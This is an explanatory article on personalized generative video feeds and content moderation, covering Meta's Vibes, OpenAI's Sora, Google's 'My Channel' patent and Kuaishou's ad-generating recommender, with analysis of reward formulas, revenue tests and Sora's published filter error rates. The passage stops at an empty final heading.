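# Personalized generative feeds: moderation when videos are made for each viewer

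## What a personalized generative feed is

A personalized generative feed is a scrolling feed in which AI produces the items, such as short videos, and tailors them to one viewer or a narrow group of viewers. On TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, people still film or edit most items, and software called a recommender system only chooses which ones to show each viewer. A personalized generative feed combines a recommender system with a generative model, which produces new images or video from a description.

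In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched the Sora app, both with feeds made up entirely of AI-generated video. At launch, neither app made videos for each individual viewer, but Meta has since told investors that it intends to go further.

Such feeds matter for moderation because platforms mainly judge each item by itself against content rules, without regard to who sees it or what else that person sees. This practice, called item-level moderation, developed around videos that many people watch, and some of the usual checks depend on many people seeing the same item. The more closely a feed fits its items to the viewer, the fewer people see each one. An account of moderation should therefore be exact about how personal a given feed is.

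### How an ordinary feed chooses

A recommender system chooses from a pool of items that already exist. On a large platform, the pool is too big to examine in full each time somebody swipes, so the system works in stages.

The first stage, retrieval, is rough and takes little computation. A common method represents every viewer and item as a list of numbers, trained so that viewers end up close to the items they have responded to. The system then fetches the few hundred or few thousand items nearest to the viewer.

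A larger model ranks what is left. For each item, it predicts the chance of several responses, such as finishing the video, sharing it or hiding it. These measured responses are called engagement. The platform multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results. For example, finishing might count 1, sharing 5 and hiding −20. A clip with a 60% chance of being finished, 2% of being shared and 1% of being hidden then scores 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5. A clip with a 40% chance of being finished, 8% of being shared and 0.5% of being hidden scores 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7, so it ranks higher. A last stage applies simple rules to remove videos the viewer has already seen, break up runs by the same creator and push down anything moderators have marked as borderline. Whatever the viewer does next becomes data for the following round.

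Language models have made this selection much more fine-grained. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that a language model now processes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram and analyses it for attributes such as topic and tone. Instagram users can also tune their recommendations by writing instructions in plain language. YouTube introduced a similar feature, Custom Feeds, in autumn 2026 (Yildirim, *Google Wants to Make AI TV Shows Starring You*, 2026).

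None of this makes a new video, though the word "generative" can mislead. On the July call, Meta also announced a "Generative Recommender" for advertising, a new way of choosing ads that uses language models to predict the best one for each person. A recommender can be generative in that engineering sense even if people made every item in the feed.

### Five degrees of personalization

"Personalized" covers several quite different arrangements, and it helps to put them on a scale.

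1. The system ranks shared items that people made. This is the ordinary feed just described.
2. The system ranks shared items that AI made. Somebody typed a prompt, a model produced a clip, and the clip joined a pool from which any viewer may receive it. The order is personal and the clips are not.
3. The system chooses among generated variants. A model produces several versions of one item, say with different openings, voices or backgrounds, and the recommender picks a version for each viewer.
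4. The system generates for a narrow interest group. A description of what the group likes goes into the prompt, and every member of the group may receive the same result.
5. The system generates for one person. The viewer's own history, profile or likeness goes into the prompt, and perhaps nobody else ever sees the item.

The big change is from choosing items to making them. At the first two degrees, an item exists before the system considers a particular viewer. Generated variants also exist beforehand, but somebody produced them to provide a choice. Once a system generates for a group or a person, information about viewers shapes the item itself.

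The degrees of personalization have no sharp boundaries. A group can be so narrow that generating for it hardly differs from generating for one person, and a single app can mix degrees, with a mostly shared feed and an occasional item made for the viewer alone. A video made for one person costs more per viewer than one made for a group of ten thousand, which discourages the most personalized feeds.

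A feed also differs from a tool in who asks for the video. Video generators already make videos for one person, but that person types the prompt and knows what they asked for. In a feed at the top of the scale, the system writes the prompt and the viewer gets the video without asking for it.

Advertising has gone furthest into the middle of the scale. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the July call that 9 million small businesses use at least one of its AI ad-making tools, and that its new image model can produce better variations of an ad from what the advertiser supplies. Combining those variations with a system that predicts the best ad for each person produces personalization of the third degree on a very large scale. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, went a step further with an advertising system that turns viewing histories into new videos.

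### Where Vibes and Sora stood

Meta launched Vibes on 25 September 2025 as a feed inside its Meta AI app and on the web. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) described a range of AI-made videos "from creators and communities". Viewers could make a clip from scratch or remix one from the feed with new visuals, music or a different style, then post the result to Vibes, send it to friends or share it to Instagram and Facebook. The feed would "become more personalized over time", but the announcement described no personalization beyond a better ordering of clips that other users had prompted.

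Sora followed on 30 September, by invitation, on iPhones in the United States and Canada. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that users could make 10-second clips from a prompt or a photo, and could put themselves into a scene after recording their face and voice to verify their identity. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the feed by default heavily favoured people the viewer followed or interacted with, and it also favoured videos the viewer seemed likely to use as inspiration for their own. OpenAI wrote that it was not optimizing for time spent in the feed. Users could instruct the recommender in ordinary language, and parents could turn off personalization for their children.

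These aims are unusual for a ranking system, but they did govern one. Fortune (2025) described both apps as highly personalized because they recommended new videos based on what people had already engaged with. That is accurate, but almost any short-video app does the same. Two Sora users with the same friends could easily see the same clip. Both products therefore began at the second degree, with personal rankings of shared AI-made items.

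Sora did not stay long enough to move. OpenAI withdrew it in April 2026. Vibes lasted longer and grew, at least by Meta's account. On Meta's earnings call in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*, management told investors that retention looked good, that usage was growing week over week, and that people were creating more than ten times as much media in the Meta AI app as before the launch. (These are a company's own selected figures. A tenfold rise in creation also reveals little about how many people watch.)

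In February 2026 Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app. Pulse Nigeria's *Meta Gives Its AI‑Generated Video Feature “Vibes” an App of Its Own* reported the company's explanation that users were taking to the format to create, discover and share AI video with friends. So people still made the clips. According to a Meta help page for the Vibes app, the company can, depending on the region, use people's interactions with its AI products to personalize content and ads. A user's requests to the generator can therefore become evidence of what that user likes, and a typed request is a much more explicit signal than a pause over a video.

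Vibes was still around in August 2026, when Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* listed it among Meta's experimental apps. The article covered the release of another, Pocket, which has the same structure as Vibes but with games instead of videos. Users generate small games from text prompts, and others can play, repost and remix them in a scrolling feed. Meta has been trying out many apps at once. *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that by 1 December the company had announced its twelfth of the year, a guide to local events. Because Meta experiments with so many apps, the inclusion of Vibes among them is weak evidence that the company has settled on generated video as the future of its main feeds.

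### Steps towards items made for one person

In September 2024, before Vibes, Meta announced a test that placed unrequested AI-made images in some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds under the label "Imagined for you". The company based the images on a person's interests or on current trends, and some could show the person's own face. People could swipe to generate more. The test generated content for individual viewers, but it used still images, which made up only a small part of an otherwise ordinary feed.

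OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse on the same day that Meta released Vibes. Pulse does research overnight based on a subscriber's past chats and stated interests, and presents the results the next morning as a short set of cards. It belongs at the fifth degree because the cards are written for one reader, who did not ask for them individually. It differs from a video feed in its medium and in having an end.

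Meta has similar plans for video. On the company's earnings call of 28 January 2026 (Goldman 2026, *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*), Zuckerberg said that its present apps feel like algorithms that recommend content. Soon, he said, users would find an AI that understands them and can show them great content "or even generate great personalized content for you" (quoted in Yildirim).

On 7 July, Meta presented two models in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*. The image model can draw on Instagram for social context, the kind of input needed to personalize an item. Three weeks later, on the July call, Zuckerberg linked both models to the feed. The apps already draw on two large sets of content, one from friends and people the user follows and one from creators the user does not follow. Zuckerberg said the new models would add "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content".

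Zuckerberg controls Meta, and he stated this direction twice in six months. But he was telling investors about future plans, and he gave no launch date for such a feed. His wording could also describe a less personalized feed. A feed that used a good recommender to choose from a vast stock of user-prompted clips would be nearly infinite and loosely personalized, but it would still be Vibes. By contrast, Meta described its advertising tools in the present tense, and those products already exist.

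By the October 2026 call, attention had moved to Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user. It has the same name as the image and video models. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) led with Zuckerberg's figure of more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half. The agent may learn a lot about what its user wants, although it is not a feed.

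Google has described the fifth degree in the most detail, in a patent application for "My Channel", a television channel of AI-made shows for one viewer. Google filed the application in May 2025, and the US patent office published it on 19 November 2026. According to Mediasat's *Google patent application describes an AI TV channel starring the viewer* (2026), the system would build a prompt from the viewer's preferences and watch history, context such as location and device language, and demographics such as age group. A language model would then create videos that match the pacing and story structure of the viewer's favourites. In the fuller version, an avatar built from the viewer's photos plays the lead, with the viewer's voice recreated, and a second language model can add current news or sports scores to the prompt. Before playback, another module inserts at least one advertisement.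 New videos would come on a fixed schedule or on request. The application also claims a version in which the system writes the prompt without the viewer entering anything.

The application is useful here as a worked design because it shows which data engineers at a company with a very large video business would use. It is not evidence that anybody is watching such a channel. Companies file for many things they never build, and a patent examiner has rejected this application, as Cybernews' *Google tries to patent an AI TV channel* also notes, although Google may still amend it or appeal.

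### How platforms check items one at a time

Platforms combine several tools for item-level moderation, and some depend more than others on a shared pool of videos.

Automated classifiers do most of the moderation. A classifier is a model that takes in an item (frames, sound, caption) and estimates, for each rule, how likely the item is to break it. The platform sets thresholds for these scores, removing items with high scores, sending those in a middle band to a human reviewer and leaving the rest alone. Violations are rare, which makes them hard to catch without also flagging many harmless items. Suppose that 1,000 items in a million break a rule, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 bad items and 9,990 good ones, so about 92% of its flags are mistakes. Raising the threshold reduces these mistakes but lets more bad items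 through. Because classifiers don't need an audience, they are the easiest moderation tool to apply to a feed for one person. On Instagram, Meta already uses the output of the language model that analyses each public post for both ranking and enforcing content rules.

Matching against known items takes less computation and is more certain. Once moderators have confirmed that an image or video is, for instance, child abuse material, the platform computes and stores a short code for it, called a hash. An ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the picture stays similar. PDQ, an open-source method from Meta, turns an image into 256 bits and counts two images as a match if they differ by at most a few dozen bits. Companies share databases of these hashes so that one can block a video that another has removed. The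 method finds only copies or near copies of items somebody has already identified. A newly generated clip usually has no match in the database, even when it shows the same kind of thing as many banned clips.

User reports catch content that automated systems miss. A viewer taps a button and picks a reason, and the platform adds the item to a queue, often ranked by the number of reports, the likely severity and how fast the item is spreading. The number of reports depends heavily on the size of the audience. If one viewer in 10,000 reports a bad video, a video with a million views collects about 100 reports. Ten thousand different videos with one viewer each collect about one report in total, and it concerns a video that no one else will see. Reports also come from people who object to what they see, so a viewer is unlikely to report a video that suits them perfectly.

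Human reviewers decide the cases that classifiers flag or users report. A reviewer sees the item, the rule in question and usually some context, such as the caption or the account's record, then removes the item, restricts it or leaves it up. The poster can often appeal. These decisions also help train the next version of the classifier, so a modest number of human judgements can influence many automatic ones. When OpenAI launched Sora, it combined automated checks with teams of human moderators, which it was expanding to review bullying cases quickly. People are slower and more expensive than software, so platforms assign them to cases where a decision could benefit many viewers. A video with only one viewer will rarely get priority based on audience size alone.

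Shared notes and labels add information to an item without removing it. On X, and since 2025 on Meta's apps in the United States, volunteers write short notes under misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X's algorithm estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's general viewpoint, subtracts that part, and publishes a note only if what remains is high enough. In practice, this requires approval from people who normally disagree. It also requires many raters to see the same post, but nobody else sees an item made for one viewer. Labels that mark an item as AI-made are easier to apply, because the company that runs the generator can attach them when it creates the item. But in a feed where AI made every item, such labels don't help viewers tell one item from another.

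## How a system turns viewing history into a new video

Kuaishou's advertising system uses a person's viewing history to generate a new video without anyone typing a prompt. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes the system's design and the results of a live test. Kuaishou has deployed the system on a platform with more than 400 million daily active users, but it makes only advertisements.

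The paper's title plays on "generative recommendation", a name also used for many systems that only choose existing items, such as Meta's Generative Recommender. A common kind writes a description of what the viewer is likely to want next, and software looks up items that fit. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for systems that generate the content itself. Kuaishou's system writes the description and then makes a video from it instead of only searching a library.

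### Describing a video in a few codes

The description is a semantic ID, a short string of discrete codes for what a video is about or how it is made. Unlike ordinary IDs, which are arbitrary, similar semantic IDs indicate similar videos. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta et al., 2023) brought the idea into recommendation with a model that predicts the semantic ID of the next item from a user's history. Because the codes come from an item's content, the model can recommend items that nobody has watched yet. Google, Kuaishou and Meta have since used semantic IDs in their ranking models, according to the tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026).

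To produce the codes, a model first turns the video into a long list of numbers. A technique called residual quantization then approximates that list in steps. As *When Do Pretrained Audio Representations Help Music Recommendation?* (2026) explains, the first code is a rough match, and each later code approximates whatever the earlier ones left over. With a single number in place of a list, 0.637 might become 0.6, then 0.03, then 0.007. (Real codes stand for learned patterns and not decimal places, but the refinement works in the same way.)

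Cheng and colleagues give every video two semantic IDs, one for content (its topics and what is on screen) and one for creative style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. A captioning model writes a separate description of each aspect. A vision-language model then processes the video with each description in turn, producing two lists of numbers, and a training penalty discourages overlap between them. This separation lets the system change a video's style while keeping its subject. Different videos also end up with the same code less often. The collision rate, which measures this, was 2.62%, compared with 18.24% for an earlier Kuaishou method with equally many codes.

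### From one viewer's history to a finished ad

The paper's worked example is a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in life as a young mother, baby care, household essentials and good value. Cheng and colleagues call this a representative profile, so it describes a type of viewer more than a particular customer.

The recommender takes in her fixed details, such as age, gender, region and type of device, and her past behaviour on the app. It predicts a semantic ID one code at a time, basing each code on her data and the codes before it. At each step it keeps up to 512 of the most probable strings of codes, so it ends up with many candidate interests for her. Kuaishou trains the recommender continuously on fresh logs of what people watch, click and buy, so other viewers' behaviour also keeps changing its predictions for her.

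A video generator needs a description of what to show, so a language model with 8 billion parameters translates the string of codes into a script. To train it, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write shot-by-shot scripts for existing videos, then taught their own model to reproduce each script from the video's codes. The scripts specify scenes, camera movement, pacing and visual style. For advertising, the model also receives facts about the product and the marketing themes. A script for a nappy ad might open on a parent at a changing table in soft morning light, cut to the packet and close on the price. A viewer whose codes pointed to fast comic sketches would get a different script for the same nappies.

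The generated scripts lose some detail. They scored about 0.81 for similarity to the reference texts, where 1 is a perfect match, and a model four times larger reached only 0.82. Kuaishou kept the smaller model because it costs less to run.

Three software agents then carry out the script:

- The visual agent plans a storyboard with scenes, layouts and timings.
- The audio agent adds speech and music that fit the scene changes.
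- The effects agent adds subtitles, transitions and the call to action, the line or button that invites the viewer to buy.

All three agents are the same 32-billion-parameter language model with different instructions and tools. The tools include Kuaishou's own models for making video from text or from a still image. Each agent receives the decisions of the ones before it, and the system can save time by reusing the computation already done on that shared text. A final loop checks whether picture, sound and effects fit together, and allows at most two rounds of revision.

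In a blind comparison, human judges preferred the agents' videos 52.9% of the time and those from a fixed production pipeline 34.4% of the time; the rest were ties. The 20 judges included algorithm engineers, product managers and advertising clients, so their ratings may not reflect how ordinary viewers respond to an ad.

### What counts as success

The models learn partly through reinforcement learning. The system produces several candidates for the same input, a formula gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring candidates more likely. With simpler symbols than the paper's, the formula is:

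R = F − λ₁ · max(0, A₀ − A) − λ₂ · max(0, Q₀ − Q)

F is user feedback, A is interest alignment and Q is video quality. A₀ and Q₀ are the minimum acceptable values of A and Q, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily the formula penalizes a shortfall. Training maximizes user feedback, provided the video matches the predicted interest closely enough and is well enough made.

Feedback combines what viewers did, including clicks, likes, saves and purchases, with an estimate from Kuaishou's ranking models of how viewers would respond. The researchers add the estimate because the real actions are rare and arrive late. Alignment measures how closely the script and the finished video match the predicted codes. Quality is the sum of scores for the picture, the fit between sound and picture, and the subtitles and effects.

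Suppose, for illustration, that the alignment standard is 0.80, λ₁ is 2, and every candidate passes on quality. An ad with feedback of 0.50 but alignment of only 0.72 gets a reward of 0.50 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.34. An ad with feedback of 0.45 and alignment of 0.85 gets the higher reward, 0.45. Raising the second ad's alignment to 0.95 would not increase its reward, because only feedback counts once an ad meets both standards.

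Each standard is a model's average score before reinforcement learning plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 1.1 for the video agents, on both alignment and quality. It is 0.8 for the translator and 0.3 for the recommender, which have no quality standard. During training, a controller adjusts the penalties according to how far candidates fall short.

The published formula has no term for the viewer's welfare. It doesn't measure whether the woman in the example was glad of her purchase a week later, whether she could afford it, or whether the ad played on worries about her baby. The feedback term is somewhat related to her welfare, since people often like and buy things that are good for them. The "interest alignment" term compares a video with a prediction of what she will respond to, not with what would benefit her. The video quality term measures craft, so a false claim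 in a clear voice over well-lit footage could still score highly.

Cheng and colleagues describe a loop that checks whether an ad's sound fits its picture, but no step that checks the ad against content rules before viewers see it. Kuaishou may well screen these ads elsewhere in its pipeline, and engineers would have little reason to discuss that at length in a paper about their system.

### What the live test measured

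Kuaishou compared ad revenue across versions of the system on live traffic.

| System | Revenue against the older recommender | Revenue against the generative recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Generative recommender, choosing existing ads | +3.526% | baseline |
| The same, with separate codes for content and style | +4.460% | +0.902% |
| Full system, which also makes videos | +5.462% | +1.870% |

The figures from Cheng and colleagues don't support their claim that personalized video generation produced the whole 1.870% gain. The version in the middle row still chose among existing ads, and its better codes alone brought in 0.902%. The final step added about 0.96% (1.05462 / 1.04460), but it introduced generated videos and the reward training together, so these numbers don't isolate the videos' contribution.

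The paper doesn't report the length of the test, error bars, or the share of ads in the test that the system had generated. Without that share, the result is hard to interpret. A 1% overall rise in revenue would mean roughly 10% more revenue from each generated ad if one ad in ten was generated, but only about 1% more if nearly all were.

The gain of about 1% from generating videos is a lot of money for a large advertising business, but better selection has brought in more. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, reported up to 4.2% more revenue when Kuaishou replaced its older recommender with GR4AD, the generative recommender that the table's baseline draws on. In October, Xiao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, reported a further 3.07%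 over GR4AD without making any new videos. These tests may have covered different periods and traffic, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the 3.07% gain from better selection suggests that a fixed library of ads was not yet limiting Kuaishou very much.

### Making videos ahead of viewing

Predicting the woman's interests takes about 100 milliseconds, fast enough to happen between two swipes. Writing the script takes about 2.5 seconds, and making the video takes about 180 seconds. Viewers won't wait three minutes for an advertisement, so Kuaishou makes videos some minutes ahead of viewing, stores them by code and reuses them, a method called nearline generation.

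When the woman opens the app, the system searches the store for videos that match her predicted codes. If one matches on both content and style, she gets it at once. If only the content matches, she gets a video on the right subject in a different style, and the system adds the missing style to the production queue, where styles in frequent demand go first. If no stored video has her content codes, she gets the nearest match, and the system gives her codes priority for future production. She may have closed the app by the time that new video is ready, so its first viewer may be someone else with the same predicted interest.

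A production line that makes one video at a time, at 180 seconds each, makes 480 a day. Without reuse, making one new video a day for each of 400 million users would take more than 800,000 such lines running around the clock.

The codes would allow much finer tailoring. Four layers of 8,192 codes give 8,192⁴, or about 4.5 quadrillion, possible content combinations. That is about 11 million for every daily user, not counting style. The live recommender may use far fewer. An appendix lists a training input of two content codes and one style code, which would fit a model that predicts two codes of each kind. Two layers allow only about 67 million combinations.

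Neither number is a good measure of how personal the ads are. The codes describe videos and don't identify the woman. Any viewer whose history leads to the same prediction can get the same ad, and storing videos is worthwhile only because many viewers get the same codes. Kuaishou's system generates videos for an interest and not strictly for one person, which puts it at the fourth of the five degrees of personalization. A rare combination of codes could still produce a video that only one person sees. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many people see a typical generated video, which may be the most important number for moderation.

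The researchers want to speed up the agents and move towards generating videos on the fly. Faster generation would remove one reason for sharing videos between viewers, but each video would still cost money to make.

### Ads that change from one viewing to the next

*NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) describes a more personal design, in which ads evolve each time a person sees one. It is a research proposal with small experiments, not a deployed system.

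The system's memory holds a profile of the user, the current viewing context and a record of earlier ads and the user's reactions to them. The profile includes unstated needs and buying habits, such as sensitivity to price. In one example, a series of ads promotes an espresso machine. The first ad shows a weekday annoyance, rushing out and then waiting for coffee. The next introduces a cosy coffee routine at home, and another extends it to weekend brunch. Only the last gives the product details and pushes harder for a sale. If a viewer swipes away early, the next ad opens faster and is more informative. The system plans the whole sequence, so an ad's purpose may depend on ads the viewer has already seen.

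NextAds has a moderation component, the Verifier, which checks each candidate ad before release for unsafe topics, deceptive patterns, breaches of platform policy, use of sensitive personal information, stereotypes and missing rights to images or voices. In a demonstration, it flagged an unauthorized portrait of a celebrity, and the system replaced the picture. But the measured experiments used only the components that plan and produce ads, and Xu and colleagues give no figure for how many violations the Verifier catches or misses.

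Those experiments covered 50 users in each of two tasks, with five products per user, and an AI model scored the results out of ten. For standalone ads, tailoring raised the score for matching a user's tastes in content from 1.52 to 5.09. When ads were inserted into a video the user was already watching, tailored ads blended in much better, but they represented the product less accurately (7.89 against 9.58). Each user's ads also became much more alike, with the diversity score falling from 9.64 to 2.80. Some mistakes were specific to personalization. For example, an Adidas ad for someone interested in Nike could pick up patterns resembling Nike's Swoosh.

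By October, Kuaishou had tested something close to this on live traffic. *MAPS* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a script from a user's profile, which also reflects the video they are watching. A video model then turns the script into an ad. After each showing, a component called the Reflector estimates whether a weak response came from an inaccurate profile or a poor script, and sends a small correction to the relevant part.

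The live test took place "in a specific scenario" that the paper does not name. MAPS raised the click-through rate by 2.87%, the conversion rate by 2.74% and revenue per user by 9.85% compared with a generative recommender that chose existing ads. The revenue gain is surprisingly large next to the other two. If the conversion rate means purchases per click, the first two gains combine to about 5.7%, so the rest would have to come from something else, such as more valuable conversions or more ads per user. The paper does not explain the gap. Without knowing the scenario, it is unclear whether MAPS improves on the 1.870% that Cheng and colleagues reported or whether Kuaishou tested it where tailoring helps most.

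MAPS looks closer to generation for one person because its input is a written profile of that person rather than a code that many viewers can share. However, Wang and colleagues do not report latencies or say whether several viewers can receive the same video. Their reward for training the scriptwriter gives 30% of the weight to a well-formed script, 40% to fit with the user and 30% to accuracy about the product. The accuracy part penalizes exaggerated claims, which a moderator would also care about. The reward does not include clicks and purchases, which are used later by the Reflector, and there is still no term for the viewer's welfare. MAPS's Reflector is much like the one in NextAds, but its published design has no counterpart to the Verifier.

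### Meta's advertising tools

Meta has its own video model and a larger audience than Kuaishou, but in the advertising tools it has described, making ads and choosing which ads to show are separate steps.

Meta's method of choosing ads has come to resemble the first half of Kuaishou's system. AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs* describes a model called GenRecs, for which language models label every ad with "semantic tokens" covering attributes such as brand, colour and style. A smaller model then predicts which ads a person will find relevant. Meta uses this prediction to fetch existing ads from a pool of tens of millions, whereas Kuaishou passes a similar prediction to a video generator. Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, also makes no ads despite its name (Meta, 2026). Meta's gains are similar in size to Kuaishou's. AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue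 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs* reports that conversions in targeted audience segments have risen by nearly 2% since Meta launched its Generative Recommender on Facebook feeds.

Advertisers start the production process. In Meta's Ads Creative Studio, marketers generate versions of one video with different sound, lengths, captions or end scenes, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (2026) describes a tool for selected advertisers that generates new ads based on what has worked, tests them and uses the results for the next round. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes another system in use at Meta, which generates candidate messages with help from past test results, tries a limited set on live traffic and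 moves traffic away from the weak ones. The last two systems respond to viewers, but they look for messages that work well across an audience rather than writing a message for one person.

Text ads elsewhere have gone a little further. *Interactor* (2026) describes a search-advertising system that writes ad descriptions and then picks a personalized combination of ad components. A single ad can have thousands of these combinations. The system's new description writer raised revenue by 0.74% in a test of more than 60 million ad impressions, and it has handled the main traffic since late May 2026. Generating text takes much less computing than generating video, which probably explains why one ad can have so many versions.

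On Meta's October 2025 earnings call, Marketing Dive reported, Mark Zuckerberg described a future in which a business supplies its objectives and financial details, and Meta's software handles everything from making the ad to personalizing and targeting it. This is a stated aim, and of the deployed systems described here, only Kuaishou's turn a prediction about a viewer into a new video.

### From advertisements to ordinary feeds

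Kuaishou's results show that a company can predict a viewer's interest, turn the prediction into a usable video in about three minutes, and do this within a service for hundreds of millions of people while its ad revenue goes up. Whether profit also goes up is less certain, because neither Kuaishou paper reports what the videos cost to make.

Much of the same system could also make videos for an ordinary feed. Cheng and colleagues made product information optional, so their translator can write a script from the codes alone. But they ran their live test only on advertising, where the task is easier in some respects. A product gives the system something definite to show, and a single sale can pay for a lot of computation. An ordinary video has to be worth watching for its own sake, and it earns money only through the ads around it. Viewers might also tolerate an occasional generated ad but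 abandon a feed made up entirely of generated videos. Ad revenue can't show whether they would, so a test on ordinary videos would have to measure whether people keep coming back.

Revenue also does not measure how strongly the ads influence people, because it can rise whether an ad persuades someone or reaches someone who was about to buy anyway. Clicks are not a better measure of influence. In an experiment by Anuj Kapoor and Madhav Kumar, an Indian online retailer sent more than 21,000 customers one of three kinds of WhatsApp message. Personalized AI videos had a click rate 9.4 percentage points higher than personalized images and 6.5 points higher than a generic video, according to Market Business News' *Personalized AI video ads drew more clicks in a WhatsApp experiment*. The generic video therefore beat the personalized images by about 3 points, so part of the apparent effect of personalization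 may come from the video format. Each customer also received only one message, and the click results do not show whether completed sales rose.

Advertising also differs from an ordinary personalized generative feed in who is responsible for a video. Each Kuaishou ad has a business that supplied the product and can answer for what the video claims about it. In an ordinary generative feed, a video may have no advertiser or creator responsible for it, and the platform may be the only party that could have checked it before someone watched.

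## The case for screening every video as it is generated

If only the platform can check a video before someone watches it, it can at least check every one. On this view, a personalized generative feed makes user reports and hash matching less effective, but the platform's control over both the generator and the feed more than makes up for this.

TikTok can scan an upload before publishing it, but by then the video exists and its maker can post it elsewhere. TikTok also has little reliable information about how the video was made. A company that generates videos can refuse a prompt, so the video is never made. If it accepts the prompt, it can inspect the video before anyone sees it, including the person who asked for it. It can also attach a record of the video's origin and log the prompt, the viewer data that went into it and the score from every check. Taking down an upload removes one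 video, but if a harmful generated video gets through, engineers can trace how it arose and correct the generator, which protects every later viewer.

These checks work as well for an audience of one as for an audience of a million. They would also cost little time. Kuaishou's system needs about three minutes to make a video, so a few seconds of screening would barely delay it. Mistakes matter less too. When a platform wrongly removes an upload, a person loses their work and may appeal. When it wrongly blocks a video that nobody asked for, the system can just make another, so the platform can afford much stricter thresholds. (Stricter thresholds still have a cost if they regularly block a whole subject, such as recovery from an eating disorder.)

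A feed that writes its own prompts also has no user trying to get around the rules by rewording refused requests. It could still produce harmful videos by accident or because its training rewarded them.

A generator could also make videos that fit limits a viewer has set. Suppose someone who has stopped drinking asks not to see alcohol. An ordinary feed has to detect the wine in the background of a cooking video and then drop the whole video. A generator could make the same cooking video with water on the table. Sora offered a weaker version of this control by letting viewers choose among existing clips by mood, as NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) reported.

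### OpenAI's layers of checks

*The Sora feed philosophy* (OpenAI, 2026) set out this approach in February, less than three months before OpenAI withdrew the app. OpenAI applied its first safeguards as each video was created, which it could do because Sora generated every post. Automated tools then scanned everything in the feed, and another filter removed unsuitable videos from teenagers' accounts. Staff reviewed user reports and checked feed activity for anything the software had missed.

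OpenAI wanted strong guardrails where the risks were highest and a "report + takedown" system for the rest, because it thought too many restrictions would stifle creativity. That was a reasonable compromise for an app where people share clips. But in a feed made for each viewer, a report would usually come too late, because the only viewer would already have seen the video.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety document published at launch, describes the checks in more detail. Before generation, classifiers examined the prompt and could block it. After generation, they examined video frames, the audio transcript and a written description of the scene. The final checks included classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to apply its content policies. OpenAI used stricter thresholds for users who might be under 18 and for videos in the feed.

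To evaluate the checks, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to produce prohibited material. It ran the prompts through a version of the video model that did not refuse requests, graded the resulting videos and tested whether the live safety system blocked the right ones.

| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
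| Prohibited political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |
| Sexual content, with a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |

The checks missed between 0.3% and 4.9% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked between 0.9% and 5.4% of harmless ones. The self-harm category had both the fewest misses and the most wrongful blocks, probably because OpenAI set a stricter threshold there.

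These rates are good, but a large feed would still let through many videos that break the rules. Suppose a system makes 10 million videos a day and one in a thousand breaks a rule. The check would miss 490 of those 10,000 videos at the miss rate for violence, and 30 at the rate for self-harm. Real rates could differ in either direction, because OpenAI ran the test itself and used prompts that people had written to cause trouble.

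The table covers the check on finished videos, so the check on prompts may have stopped some of the videos that the first check missed. But the two checks can catch mostly the same cases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the safety document for a later image generator, therefore measures how much the prompt check adds. Suppose the image check catches 95 of 100 bad images and the prompt check catches 60. If 58 of those 60 are among the 95, the prompt check adds only two, and three bad images still get through.

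### How Meta moderates Vibes

Meta's published rules for Vibes look much more like the rules for uploads. Its *Community Standards* apply to AI-generated content as they do to everything else. Meta warns users in its help pages that the generator may produce something that breaks those standards, depending on their prompt. If a user shares such a video, Meta may remove it and restrict or disable the user's account. People can also report videos they think violate their privacy.

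Meta may well screen prompts and outputs too, and its generator does refuse some requests. But its help pages hold the person who shares a video responsible for it, and they don't include error rates comparable to OpenAI's. That arrangement depends on a person choosing to share each video, as happens with public posts on Vibes. If Meta builds the feed that Mark Zuckerberg has described to investors, there may be no such person for account penalties to deter.

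### What outside tests found

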